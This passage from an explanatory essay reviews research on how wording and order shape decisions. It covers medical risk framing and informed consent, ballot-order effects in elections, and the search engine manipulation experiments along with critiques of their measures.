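| All three together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, set out the standard formulas. With the Geneva numbers they give:

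- Absolute risk reduction: 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points
- Relative risk reduction: 2 ÷ 6 = one third
- Number needed to treat: 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50

All three figures are correct, and the last means that, on average, doctors must give 50 people the new drug instead of the old one to prevent one death.

However, the relative figure omits the baseline death rate. Suppose the old drug's death rate were 0.06% and the new one's 0.04%. Mortality would still be a third lower, but the absolute reduction would be 0.02 percentage points, and doctors would have to treat 5,000 people to prevent one death. Someone who hears only "a third" cannot tell this case from the original one. The gap between the highest and lowest rows, 42 points for doctors and nearly 38 for patients, therefore includes the effect of leaving out the baseline.

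The comparison between survival and mortality is cleaner, because anyone can get from one to the other by subtracting from 100. Changing only that wording moved doctors by 16.5 points and patients by 15.1. The mortality wording made the treatment more appealing, whereas in the lung cancer study it had counted against surgery. Both results make sense if differences are easier to see between small numbers, since 4 is visibly less than 6 while 96 and 94 look much alike. The wording that best promotes a treatment is therefore not always the positive one, but depends on whether the difference in deaths counts for or against the treatment.

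The researchers had expected medical training to weaken the framing effect, but they found no significant differences between doctors and patients. The doctors' susceptibility also didn't vary clearly with their age, sex, specialty or place of work. Fewer than 10% of doctors called the new drug clearly better when they saw the survival figures, but more than 60% did when they saw the relative reduction.

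Some doctors saw a further description, which said that the new drug extended survival by 50%, and about 90% of them rated the new drug as better. The 50% figure follows from the other numbers only if the death rate stays constant over time. Average survival is then one divided by the death rate, so cutting the rate to two-thirds multiplies average survival by 1.5. The claim is accurate under that assumption, but a busy reader is unlikely to ask about it.

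The researchers treated the answers people gave after seeing all three descriptions together as the best available measure of what informed people think. Mortality figures alone produced the closest answers to that benchmark, while survival figures made the drug seem less appealing and the relative reduction made it seem more appealing. The benchmark is reasonable but not neutral, because two of the three descriptions counted deaths and one of those was the relative reduction. A different mix of descriptions might have produced a different benchmark.

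There are other reasons for caution. The survey asked doctors and patients for their opinion of a drug, and did not ask the doctors to prescribe it or the patients to consent to it. Some of those who did not call the new drug better may have been thinking of its side effects. Only 56% of the doctors and 65% of the patients replied, and more than a fifth of the patients who replied skipped this question.

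In *Method of Presenting Risk*, 203 medical students considered whether to encourage their mother to have chemotherapy in addition to surgery and the drug tamoxifen. Those who read the benefit as a relative risk reduction were more likely to endorse chemotherapy than those who read it as an absolute reduction, an increase in survival or the number needed to treat. Once everyone had seen all four formats, the groups' decisions no longer differed.

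Words can be even less precise than a percentage on its own. Coyle and colleagues describe a European guideline on drug labels that defines a "common" side effect as one affecting between 1% and 10% of users. A doctor who calls a 2% risk "common" is following the guideline, but a patient may well imagine something much more frequent.

### Side effects and the words that announce them

Warning patients about a side effect may also help to cause it, because they come to expect it. A nocebo effect is an unpleasant symptom caused by expectation rather than by the treatment. *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice*, a guide for clinicians, warns that clinicians can trigger such symptoms unintentionally. If "1 in 10 people get a fever" led to more fevers than "9 in 10 do not", a doctor would have a medical reason to prefer the second wording.

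In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) tested the framing of risk in three stages. First, 244 people read about four imaginary medicines and estimated their own risk of a side effect. They gave higher estimates when told the chance of having the side effect than when told the chance of avoiding it. Frequencies such as "1 in 10" also produced higher estimates than percentages. Both differences appeared for stated risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1% but not for 0.01%. The answer scale took only whole percentages, so it was too coarse for the smallest risks.

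The researchers then applied a cream to the forearms of volunteers in a heat pain experiment. They said it contained a painkiller, but it was a placebo. They told some volunteers that it caused itching in 25% of people, or 1 in 4, and others that it did not cause itching in 75%, or 3 in 4. Among the 179 who believed the story, about 11% reported itching, and the wording made no significant difference. It did not significantly change their expectations either, perhaps because they were thinking more about the heat.

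A last experiment, with 110 people, raised the stated risk of itching to 60% and added a group who were told nothing about itching. About 17% of all participants itched, and those who were warned did not itch significantly more than those who were not. Since the warning produced no detectable symptoms, these experiments could not properly test whether its wording matters. Kube and colleagues also note that a soothing cream may have been poorly suited to producing itching. Two earlier studies they cite found fewer symptoms after positive wording, and two others had less clear results. Doctors therefore have reasonable evidence that wording changes what people expect of an imaginary medicine, but only mixed evidence that it changes what they feel after taking a real one.

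### When the words also change the facts

Patients increasingly read their scan results on a hospital website before they speak to anyone. Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, asked 195 American adults to imagine being 60 and having a painful knee. All of them read the same line from a scan report describing a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. They then read a short message from a specialist, worded neutrally, in terms of degeneration, or in terms of damage. Current guidelines mostly advise against surgery for such tears in older people.

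| Wording of the message | Preferred an injection or surgery | Expected little improvement from physical therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 53.7% | 10.4% |
| Degenerative | 58.7% | 14.3% |
| Damage | 73.8% | 24.6% |

The "damage" message raised preference for an injection or surgery by 20 points compared with the neutral message, a statistically significant difference. Preference was also 15 points higher than with the "degenerative" message, but with fewer than 70 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

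The sample was also odd. The participants were online workers with an average age of 34, yet 27% said they had already had knee surgery. Although 96% had a degree, 93% said they at least sometimes needed help reading medical material. Some may have been answering without much thought, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

Even a perfect replication would not isolate the effect of wording, because the two descriptions may also differ in meaning. "Degenerative" suggests gradual wear, while "damage to the knee's cartilage cushion" suggests an injury that should be repaired. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase may have added meaning about the structure of the knee. Both descriptions may be defensible for the same scan, but a patient could reasonably draw different conclusions from them, as they could not from "96% survive" and "4% die".

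Some research on consent has the same problem. In a description of a hypothetical trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, one group read that benefit was not guaranteed and another read that there was a very small chance of benefit. Coyle and colleagues class this as risk framing, but "not guaranteed" is equally true of a 2% chance and a 90% chance. Comparing the two groups therefore partly measures the effect of telling people that the chance is small.

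### What a doctor with accurate numbers still owes the patient

British law deals mainly with which facts a patient must have. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her of a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. They did, and her son was left with severe disabilities. The obstetrician thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and believed that women who were told about the problem would ask for a caesarean.

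The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Courts had previously relied much more on what a responsible body of doctors would choose to disclose. The judges added that the information must be understandable, and that bombarding the patient with technical detail does not fulfil the duty.

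This standard probably rules out some accurate presentations. A patient who hears only that a drug cuts deaths by a third doesn't know how large the risk is. Neither does a patient who has added up the lung cancer figures and got 108 deaths, and a doctor who notices the mistake ought to correct it. But hearing that 96% survive gives a patient the same information as hearing that 4% die, so the test of material risk gives no reason to choose one over the other, even though the choice moved opinions by 15 points or more in Geneva.

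The rules for medical research also leave open how to describe risks. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to tell volunteers about anticipated benefits and potential risks, and guidelines on good clinical practice require them to explain "reasonably foreseeable risks or inconveniences". Coyle and colleagues note that neither explains how to present this information. Professional advice is sometimes more specific. For example, ACP Internist's *Put it into practice* (2008) tells doctors to state a risk in both positive and negative terms.

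Doctors could not follow a rule against all framing. *How Do Physicians Frame Medical Information in Talks With Their Patients?* (2023) analysed recorded consultations and found no case in which a physician stated a bare fact. Even "Then you can continue with it" presents the advice as the conclusion of an argument. Letting patients choose the wording would not help much either. Of 26 participants in research that van de Water and colleagues reviewed, 25 preferred positive framing. In Geneva, that would have meant using the survival figures that made the better drug look least impressive.

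Framing also makes it harder to judge whether a missing warning caused harm. A patient who sues over one generally has to show that a proper warning would have changed the decision, and the Supreme Court accepted that Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean. The wording might not have mattered there, given a risk near 10% and a safer alternative. In a closer case it could, and a court would have to decide which of several accurate warnings to imagine the doctor giving.

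## How many votes does the top of a ballot bring?

Most of the evidence on wording comes from answers to hypothetical questions. The evidence on order is better in this respect, because some governments use a lottery or rotation to decide whose name comes first on the ballot in real elections. Ballot order changes only where a name appears, whereas a search ranking also affects what people read about a candidate. So if candidates reliably get more votes when they are listed first, the position itself must be the cause.

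Unless a lottery or rotation sets the ballot order, comparing votes by position reveals little about the effect of position. Parties that arrange their own lists tend to put their strongest candidates at the top. On an alphabetical ballot, candidates with early surnames may do well for other reasons, and some may have changed their names to move up. Blom-Hansen, Elklit and colleagues (2014), in *Ballot Position and Election Results*, recall that Woodrow Wilson wrote in 1912 of office-seekers who had done so. Miller and Krosnick (1998) reviewed 24 earlier studies in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*. They judged only two free of serious design flaws, and neither had found an effect.

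### The California alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The state's supreme court then struck down that rule, and alphabetical order as well, relying partly on a study that put the advantage of first place at five points or more. The legislature introduced a lottery instead. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, describe how it works:

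1. Before each election, officials put each letter of the alphabet in an identical opaque capsule, shake the container and draw the capsules one at a time.
2. The letters form a new alphabet in the order drawn, and officials use it to sort the surnames. Campbell and Carlson share their first two letters, so their order depends on whether M or R came out earlier.
3. In local races, every ballot uses that order.
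4. In statewide races, only the first of the state's 80 assembly districts uses it. In each later district, the top name drops to the bottom and the others move up one place.

The draw takes place after the filing deadline, so nobody can use the result to decide whether to run. Ho and Imai also checked 23 of the alphabets and found no sign that officials had rigged or botched the draws.

Suppose five people are running for governor and the lottery puts one of them third. That candidate is third in District 1, second in District 2 and first in Districts 3, 8, 13 and so on, which makes 16 districts in all. The estimate is then a subtraction:

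effect of first place = average share in those 16 districts − average share in the other 64

Before the draw, each candidate had the same chance of being listed first in any given district, so the estimate is correct on average. It can still be badly wrong in a single race, because the lottery sets only the starting point of the rotation, leaving only five groups of districts where a candidate could be listed first. A Republican may happen to be listed first in the most Republican group. Researchers therefore have to combine many races, each with its own draw.

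Local races don't rotate the order of candidates' names across ballots, but there are thousands of them, so Meredith and Salant could still detect a 4.8-percentage-point advantage in winning office for the candidate listed first.

### Larger gains where voters know less

Ohio rotated names from precinct to precinct, so Miller and Krosnick had many more areas to compare than California's 80 districts. They studied 118 races from 1992 in the state's three largest counties. Order had a reliable effect in 48% of the races. The effect nearly always favoured the first name and averaged 2.5 percentage points. That average seems to leave out races with no detectable effect, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Order mattered more when the ballot did not list the candidates' parties, when the race had received little publicity and when no incumbent was running. It also mattered more in counties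 where voters knew less about politics.

Ho and Imai studied 473 candidates in 80 statewide California races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, Democrats and Republicans gained nothing measurable from being listed first. Minor-party candidates gained a few tenths of a point, which is a lot for candidates with so few votes. John Hagelin, for example, won about 0.1% of the state's presidential vote in 2000 and did 0.06 points better where he was listed first. In primaries, where all the candidates on a ballot belong to the same party, Democrats and Republicans gained about two points. The gain was 0.6 points for both parties in primaries for governor, but 7.1 points for Democrats and 3.1 for Republicans in primaries for state treasurer.

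Darren Grant found larger effects in the 2014 Texas primaries. Every candidate did better when listed first, by an average of 5.3 points and a maximum of 10.5, according to the review in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021).

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) covers the largest collection of elections, 29,076 local contests in California between 1995 and 2021. Candidates listed first averaged 33% of the vote and everyone else 22.9%. Most of that 10-point difference arises because first-listed candidates come disproportionately from small races, where everybody's share is larger. Half the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, and the average share is 50%, while only one in eight is listed first in an eight-person race, where the average share is 12.5%. After allowing for the number of candidates,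 *Alphabet Soup* estimates that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. The estimate for winning is close to Meredith and Salant's, but the two studies draw on the same archive and many of the same races.

In Denmark, people vote either for a party or for one person on its list. Parties order their own candidates, so the name at the top of a list isn't random. However, local election boards may split long ballots into columns after the parties have submitted their lists, which puts someone from partway down the list at the top of the second column. Blom-Hansen and colleagues studied over 10,000 candidates in the 2013 local and regional elections. They estimated that this position added 3.7 percentage points to a candidate's share of the personal votes cast for the party's candidates, compared with an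 average share of 11%. The effect was larger in regional elections, where voters tend to know less about the candidates. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because the person at the top of the second column is neither one of the party's favourites nor one of its last choices.

| Election | Source | Gain from the top position |
|---|---|---|
| California general elections, Democrats and Republicans | Ho and Imai | about 0 points |
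| California general elections, minor parties | Ho and Imai | 0.2 to 0.6 points |
| California general elections, candidates without a party | Ho and Imai | 2.0 points |
| California primaries, Democrats and Republicans | Ho and Imai | 1.9 and 2.2 points |
| California local elections | Freeder and colleagues | 1.3 to 1.5 points |
| Danish elections, top of second column | Blom-Hansen and colleagues | 3.7 points |
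| Texas primaries, 2014 | Grant, in MacInnis and colleagues | 5.3 points |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the primary figures are shares of one party's vote and the Danish figure is a share of personal votes. Local races should also show larger gains than statewide primaries if voters' ignorance were all that mattered, but they don't. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Freeder and colleagues found no significant effect in races for mayor and the largest effects in races for lower-profile offices such as clerk, treasurer and school board. *Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* reports a similar result from an experiment in which participants in a national internet survey read about two imaginary candidates and voted for one. The order of the names mattered more when participants had less information.

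Some candidates also gain more than others. In Freeder and colleagues' data, non-white challengers gained 1.9 points from being listed first, and white challengers gained 1.2. In counties where Democrats won less than half the presidential vote, they gained about 3 points and 1 point respectively. The researchers suggest that the top position draws attention to candidates voters would otherwise overlook. But Meredith and Salant found that first place raised incumbents' chances of winning by 2 points more than challengers', even though voters are least likely to overlook incumbents.

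### The ten-point estimate for 2000

Krosnick, Miller and Michael Tichy estimated that George W. Bush's share of the California vote in 2000 was over 9 points higher where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. This is far larger than the other published figures for prominent races. An explainer by the MIT Election Lab, updated in October 2026, still reports the difference as almost 10 points.

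Ho and Imai make a convincing case that most of this arose because the rotation happened to put Bush first in districts that were more Republican. The share of voters registered as Republicans varied with his ballot position in almost exactly the same way as his votes did, and the ballot could not have caused that because voters had registered before the election. The same comparison implies that Al Gore lost 4.5 points by being first instead of last, which is hard to believe. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions together, Bush's gain fell to about 1 point and was far from statistically significant.

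They also point out that testing seven candidates gives seven chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 10% chance of finding an effect that isn't there, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

This leaves open whether major candidates gain a little. MacInnis and colleagues object that Ho and Imai's data contained many entry errors, and that with only 80 districts the analysis should have adjusted for party registration. The later *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect* covered 402 candidates in 76 statewide California races and found a small advantage with every method of analysis it used. But *How Much is Enough?* (Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen, 2005) found little systematic evidence of an effect in the state's 1998 general election. Ho and Imai's estimates for the two main parties have standard errors of about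 half a point, so they cannot exclude gains of up to 1 point.

New Hampshire provides the best evidence that order can matter even at the top of the ballot. MacInnis and colleagues estimate that being listed first there in the 2016 presidential race gained Donald Trump 1.7 points and Hillary Clinton 1.5, even though both were very well known and the ballot showed their parties. The study's independence is open to question because the campaign committees of two New Hampshire politicians, one of them a co-author, paid Miller and Krosnick. Its section on primaries also began as expert evidence in a lawsuit over ballot order. Nearly all of these results are consistent with a gain of zero to two points for a presidential candidate, but not with a gain of ten.

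### Why the first name gains

The most popular explanation is that voters satisfice, meaning they stop at the first acceptable name. Ho and Imai suggest that voters stop because judging another candidate takes effort and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Their model implies that order should matter more when there are more candidates, and their data roughly fit this.

Meredith and Salant tested this using the many local elections that fill two or three seats at once and give each voter one vote per seat. If voters stop reading only when they run out of votes, they still have at least one left when they reach the second name, so the first and second candidates should do equally well. But in races with at least two winners and two losers, first-listed candidates won 52.3% of the time and second-listed candidates 45.4%.

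The model also predicts that third place is a bigger disadvantage, compared with second, when there are two seats than when there are three. In a two-seat race, some voters will have used both votes before they reach the third name, while in a three-seat race every voter will still have a vote left. Meredith and Salant found no sign of this difference.

Satisficing could survive if many people didn't realise they had several votes. Ballot records from one school board election with three seats suggest that most did, since 66% of those who voted in the race used all three votes. Meredith and Salant also worked out what would happen if everyone cast just one vote. Let F be the chance that a candidate falls below a voter's standard. The formulas for the gaps between positions are:

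first − second = (1 − F)²

second − third = F × (1 − F)²

The observed gap of 6.9 points between first and second implies that F is about 0.74. The gap between second and third should then be about 5 points, but it was only 1.4. These results rule out satisficing with a fixed standard as a complete explanation, but not a standard that changes as the voter reads down the list, or a mixture of satisficing and something else.

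In races with five or more candidates, being listed first added 4.4 percentage points for candidates near the top of the range of vote shares, but only 2.5 for those near the bottom. This is evidence against the idea that uninformed voters simply tick the first box while everyone else chooses on merit, because that would help strong and weak candidates equally.

Fatigue may also explain the first candidate's advantage. Miller and Krosnick argue that voters mostly search their memory for reasons to support each candidate, and find fewer for the later names as they tire. If only reasons against come to mind, the first name should suffer instead. Steadily growing fatigue should hurt the last candidate most, but in Meredith and Salant's data, candidates in the middle of the list did worst, winning about 2.5 percentage points less often than chance would predict. Those at the bottom fell short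 by about half as much. Meredith and Salant suggest that voters may pay more attention to both ends of the list.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues doubt that people read ballots in order. They tracked the eyes of 18 students choosing from Danish ballots and lists of names, and found almost no systematic reading from top to bottom. They prefer the explanation that people associate "up" with "good", though 18 students are too few to settle the question.

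None of these accounts easily explains why order would affect a vote between Trump and Clinton. MacInnis and colleagues suggest that even some well-informed voters are torn, because they have about as many reasons for one candidate as for the other, and that the order of the names is then enough to decide their vote.

### When the order seems to mean something

Voters may also treat first place as an implied endorsement. This is sensible in some states, since the MIT Election Lab notes that some list incumbents first, or the party that won the last election for governor. In California a public lottery sets the order, so a voter who knows the rules has no reason to follow it. First-listed candidates still gain there, so implied endorsement can be the main cause only if many voters don't know about the lottery.

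In North Carolina, voters seem to have guessed court candidates' parties from the order of the names. For years, ballots there showed candidates' parties in the presidential race but not in races for the state's highest courts. A Democrat who saw the Democratic presidential candidate listed first might assume that the first name in a court race was also the Democrat. But the court candidates were ordered by different rules, so the assumption was wrong about half the time.

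In 2016, for example, the ballot listed Trump above Clinton and showed their parties. Further down, in a race for the state supreme court, it listed Michael Morgan, whom the Democrats had endorsed, above the Republican Robert Edmunds and showed no parties. In most counties, the party that won the presidential vote either lost the court race or won it by a smaller margin.

Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, compared 13 such court races between 2004 and 2016. The party order matched the presidential race in seven and was reversed in six. Among voters trying to vote for their party, the reversal led an estimated 11.8% of Democrats (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 19.6%) and 15.4% of Republicans (7.8% to 23.1%) to choose the wrong candidate. In another 13 court races, where the ballot did show the parties, reversing the order had no detectable effect,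 which strongly suggests that the voters were looking for their party.

The percentages are less certain because they come from only thirteen races, even though those races include results from thousands of precincts. The researchers also had to estimate what would happen in an imaginary precinct where everyone supported the same party, because in real precincts the mistakes of Democrats and Republicans partly cancel out.

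The state was almost evenly divided, so the mistakes cancelled out and the average effect on the statewide result was close to zero. An auditor who looked only at vote totals would have concluded that the order didn't matter, even though it led more than a tenth of each party's voters to vote against their own side. Nothing on the ballot was false, but voters had good reason to trust the order in one race and were misled when they relied on it in the next.

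### From vote shares to winners

A small change in a candidate's share makes a larger difference to the result. Suppose that being first instead of second adds two points to a candidate's share in a two-way race:

- With Adams first, Adams gets 51% and Baker 49%, so Adams leads by 2 points.
- With Baker first, Adams gets 49% and Baker 51%, so Adams trails by 2 points.

Each share has changed by two points, but the margin has changed by four, because every vote Adams loses goes to Baker. If Adams is listed first and wins by less than four points, swapping the names would make Baker the winner. Rotation would put each of them first on half the ballots and leave them tied at 50%.

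In California's local elections, being listed first on the ballot gains a candidate about 1.4 points of the vote, which can raise the chance of winning by around 5 points. This is partly because many local races are close, and in a two-way race a 1.4-point gain changes the margin by 2.8 points.

Counting close races is a poor way to tell how many elections ballot order decided, because the winner may not have been listed first. In a study of Australian elections that Meredith and Salant cite, the estimated advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin in 40 of 595 races, but the first-listed candidate won only five of those 40. Meredith and Salant instead count winners directly, and estimate that the first-listed candidate wins about one in ten of the local elections that he or she would otherwise lose.

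Some of these winners may be weaker candidates. Officials who had won when listed first were 1.4 points more likely to lose their next election than other winners. However, they were also slightly more likely to run again, which accounts for much of the difference.

A gain of this size also gives people a reason to rig the draw. Before Russia's regional elections of March 2007, a supposedly random draw put the Unified Russia party first on the ballot in 8 of 14 regions. A fair draw would have done so in about two, and Meredith and Salant calculate that the chance of eight or more was less than 1 in 2,000.

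## How strongly does the order of search results steer clicks and opinions?

The order of search results can do more than the order of names on a ballot, because people open some pages and never see the rest. For a ranking to change opinions this way, a higher position has to bring a page more readers, and reading the page has to change their minds. Researchers have much firmer evidence for the first effect than for the second.

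### Position and clicks

Most clicks go to the top of the page. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, cite figures from February 2017 in which the first three results received 62.3% of clicks and the whole first page received 88.6%. If the page held ten results, the top three averaged about 21% each and the other seven about 4% each.

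These figures exaggerate the effect of position, because search engines try to put the most relevant pages first. A simple model separates the two causes:

P(click) = P(examined at that rank) × P(appealing once examined)

Suppose 90% of users look at the top search result, 30% look at the fifth, and 40% of those who look at a particular page's result want to open it. Then 36% of users click the page when it ranks first and 12% when it ranks fifth. The threefold difference comes entirely from position, because the page is equally appealing in both places.

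To measure the effect of position, researchers need to show the same page at different ranks. They can swap two results or randomize the whole list. They can also track people's eyes to see which results they look at. According to the review by Epstein and colleagues, people look longer at higher results and mostly click on those, even when better ones are further down. In a 2018 study, the marketing researcher Raluca Ursu used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. She found that a higher position brought a hotel more clicks, but once customers had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it.

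The model is too simple in one respect, since a page may seem more appealing because it is at the top. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) suggest in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that people learn to trust high positions from searches for simple facts, where the top result usually has the answer. This habit is less helpful when they ask which candidate to vote for.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard assumption behind ranking measures, that attention is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the rank. The usual weight is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for the first result, 0.63 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 0.29 for the tenth. By this formula, the top three of ten results should get 47% of the attention, but in the 2017 figures they got 70% of the first page's clicks. Part of the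 gap probably arises because the top pages are better, but Ziems and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula may not match real attention exactly.

### The search engine manipulation experiments

The best-known experiments on opinions come from the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleagues. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reported five experiments with 4,556 people. The first four asked Americans about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, whom they knew little about. The procedure was as follows:

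1. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for.
2. They researched the candidates on an imitation search engine, which offered 30 real web pages in five screens of six results.
3. One group, chosen at random, saw the most pro-Gillard pages first and the most pro-Abbott pages last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate.
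4. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

All three groups could open the same 30 pages, so the researchers varied only the order.

They summarised the results with a measure they call vote manipulation power, or VMP. Let x be the number of people in the biased groups who would vote for the candidate favoured by their ranking before the search, and x′ the number afterwards:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

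Suppose that 50 people out of 100 support the favoured candidate before searching and 70 do afterwards. Support has risen by 20 percentage points, but VMP is 40%, because it is the 20 added supporters divided by the original 50. If support had risen from 10 people to 20, VMP would have been 100% for a gain of 10 points. Readers can easily misread a VMP of 40% as meaning that 40% of people changed their minds.

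The paper gives the number of votes before and after, so the results can also be put in points.

| Experiment | Supporters of the favoured candidate | VMP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Australian election | 31 → 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22 points |
| 2. Same, order lightly disguised | 30 → 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 28 points |
| 3. Same, order better disguised | 30 → 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16 points |
| 4. Repeat of 3 with a national US sample | 701 → 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 points |
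| 5. Indian election | 728 → 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 4 points |

To disguise the order, the researchers put one page favouring the other candidate on the first screen, in fourth place in experiment 2 and in third place in experiments 3 and 4. In experiment 1, 25% of people in the biased groups made comments suggesting they had noticed the bias, while in experiment 3 nobody did. The researchers asked only whether anything about the results had bothered people, so they probably missed some who had noticed.

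The fifth experiment is the most realistic. It recruited undecided voters during India's 2014 general election and showed each a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. The effect was much smaller among these voters, who already knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a real campaign. Knowledge also seemed to reduce the effect in experiment 4, where VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew more. Ballot order shows a similar pattern.

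### How much of the effect is arithmetic?

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that vote manipulation power (VMP) exaggerates the effect of search order because it adds together the gains of rival candidates, although anyone manipulating a real election would favour only one. In India, the separate gains were 4.1 points for Gandhi, 2.3 for Kejriwal and 4.2 for Modi. Zweig therefore estimates that 2% to 4% of voters could be shifted.

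This objection is strong for the Indian experiment but much weaker for the large American one. In the American experiment, 69.9% of people chose Gillard after seeing the ranking that favoured her, compared with 53.9% in the control group, which saw a neutral order, and 32.6% of those whose ranking favoured Abbott. Replacing the neutral order with a biased one could therefore have gained about 16 points for Gillard or 21 for Abbott. The difference between the two biased orders was 37 points. These comparisons are sound regardless of any objection to VMP, because the researchers assigned the groups at random.

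*The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper in the series, points out that VMP equals the final margin when voters start out evenly split between two candidates. If support for one candidate rises from 50% to 70%, the other is left with 30%, and the margin is 40 points.

Zweig is more persuasive about the figures in the headlines. Epstein and Robertson's abstract says that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". Zweig traces this to the Indian experiment, where the overall vote manipulation power (VMP) was 10.6%. The researchers raised it to 19.8% by removing 56 people who had moved away from the candidate the ranking favoured. This cut the number who supported that candidate before the search from 728 to 672, but left the number afterwards at 805. They argued that a search engine could learn to identify such people and not show them the biased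 ranking. But they identified these people after seeing their answers, which a search engine could not do.

The press also often cites a figure of 80%, which is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the national American sample. They were one of many overlapping groups that the researchers examined, and as Zweig notes, anyone who checks enough small groups will find a very large effect in one of them by chance.

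### Warnings, other topics and repeated searches

Epstein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 3,600 people and the British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Without any warning about bias, VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. The gain in percentage points was about half that, because VMP is measured relative to the number of people who supported the favoured candidate at the start. That was about half of the participants, however popular each candidate was, because the rankings favoured Cameron in one biased group and Miliband in the other.

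| Version | VMP | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% | 20 points |
| Banner naming the candidate favoured by the ranking | 22.1% | 11 points |
| Banner, plus a label showing whom each result favoured | 13.8% | 7 points |

The labels changed what people read as well as what they thought. Participants who could see that the ranking switched sides at the 16th result clicked more on the pages around that point and spent more time on them. Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the two candidates' pages removed the effect completely. But the alternating order was their control condition and favoured neither candidate, so the absence of a shift was to be expected.

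Without a warning, noticing the bias did not seem to protect people from it. About 8% of people made comments suggesting they had noticed it, and their vote manipulation power (VMP) was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for everyone else. This does not prove that noticing bias makes people more susceptible, because those who noticed may have differed in other ways. When the only warning was a banner, people who noticed the bias shifted slightly less than those who did not.

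Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on 1,137 Americans without strong views on the topic they were given. The increases were 25.0% (roughly 13 points) on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% (roughly 16 points) on whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and 17.8% (roughly 9 points) on whether people are born gay. The method therefore shifts opinions on more than unfamiliar foreign politicians, though the participants still had little attachment to either side.

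Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether repetition strengthens the effect. Their search experiment, run in May 2016, recruited Americans undecided between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. VMP was 11.5% in a group that searched once. In another group, it rose from 14.3% after one search to 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. The rise from the first search to the third is equivalent to going from about 7 points to 11.

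The increase may have come from reading more rather than from repetition itself. People who searched three times spent about 19 minutes in total, compared with under 8 minutes for those who searched once, and each new search included pages they had not seen. The researchers also dropped anyone who opened no pages, which probably raised the average, since people who read nothing had little reason to change their minds. The researchers had not registered their methods in advance.

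### Does the order itself change minds?

These experiments share several weaknesses. The search engine had a fixed query, participants could not look anywhere else, and in the 2017 study the instructions told them to do at least some research. The vote was imaginary, and people gave their final answer right after searching. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary, but suggest that weeks of biased results could strengthen it. However, a real campaign also exposes voters to opposing advertisements, news and conversations.

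Much of the evidence also comes from one group. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes itself as the thirteenth study in the series. The 2017 experiments had three co-authors at Northeastern University and closely matched the earlier results, but they used the same imitation search engine design.

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments, including one by White and Horvitz, in which people with mild opinions moved towards the view that ranked higher. In those experiments, and in Epstein's, one side also had most of the results on the first page. People who read only that page therefore saw more arguments for that side, so their opinions could have shifted even if the order of the arguments didn't matter.

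Draws and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They chose five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and recruited people with mild opinions. Everyone saw ten results with equal numbers for and against, but the ranking had one of three levels of bias. Most people's attitudes changed after they saw the results, but the level of bias made no difference to the size of the change. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they had examined.

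This result doesn't rule out a small effect of order, but it suggests that a biased ranking works mainly by changing what people read. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another of the Epstein group's papers, offers similar evidence. In its ordinary search condition, VMP was 44.1% and participants opened an average of 4.25 pages. When all six results on the first screen favor the same candidate, someone who opens only the first four reads nothing in favor of the other.

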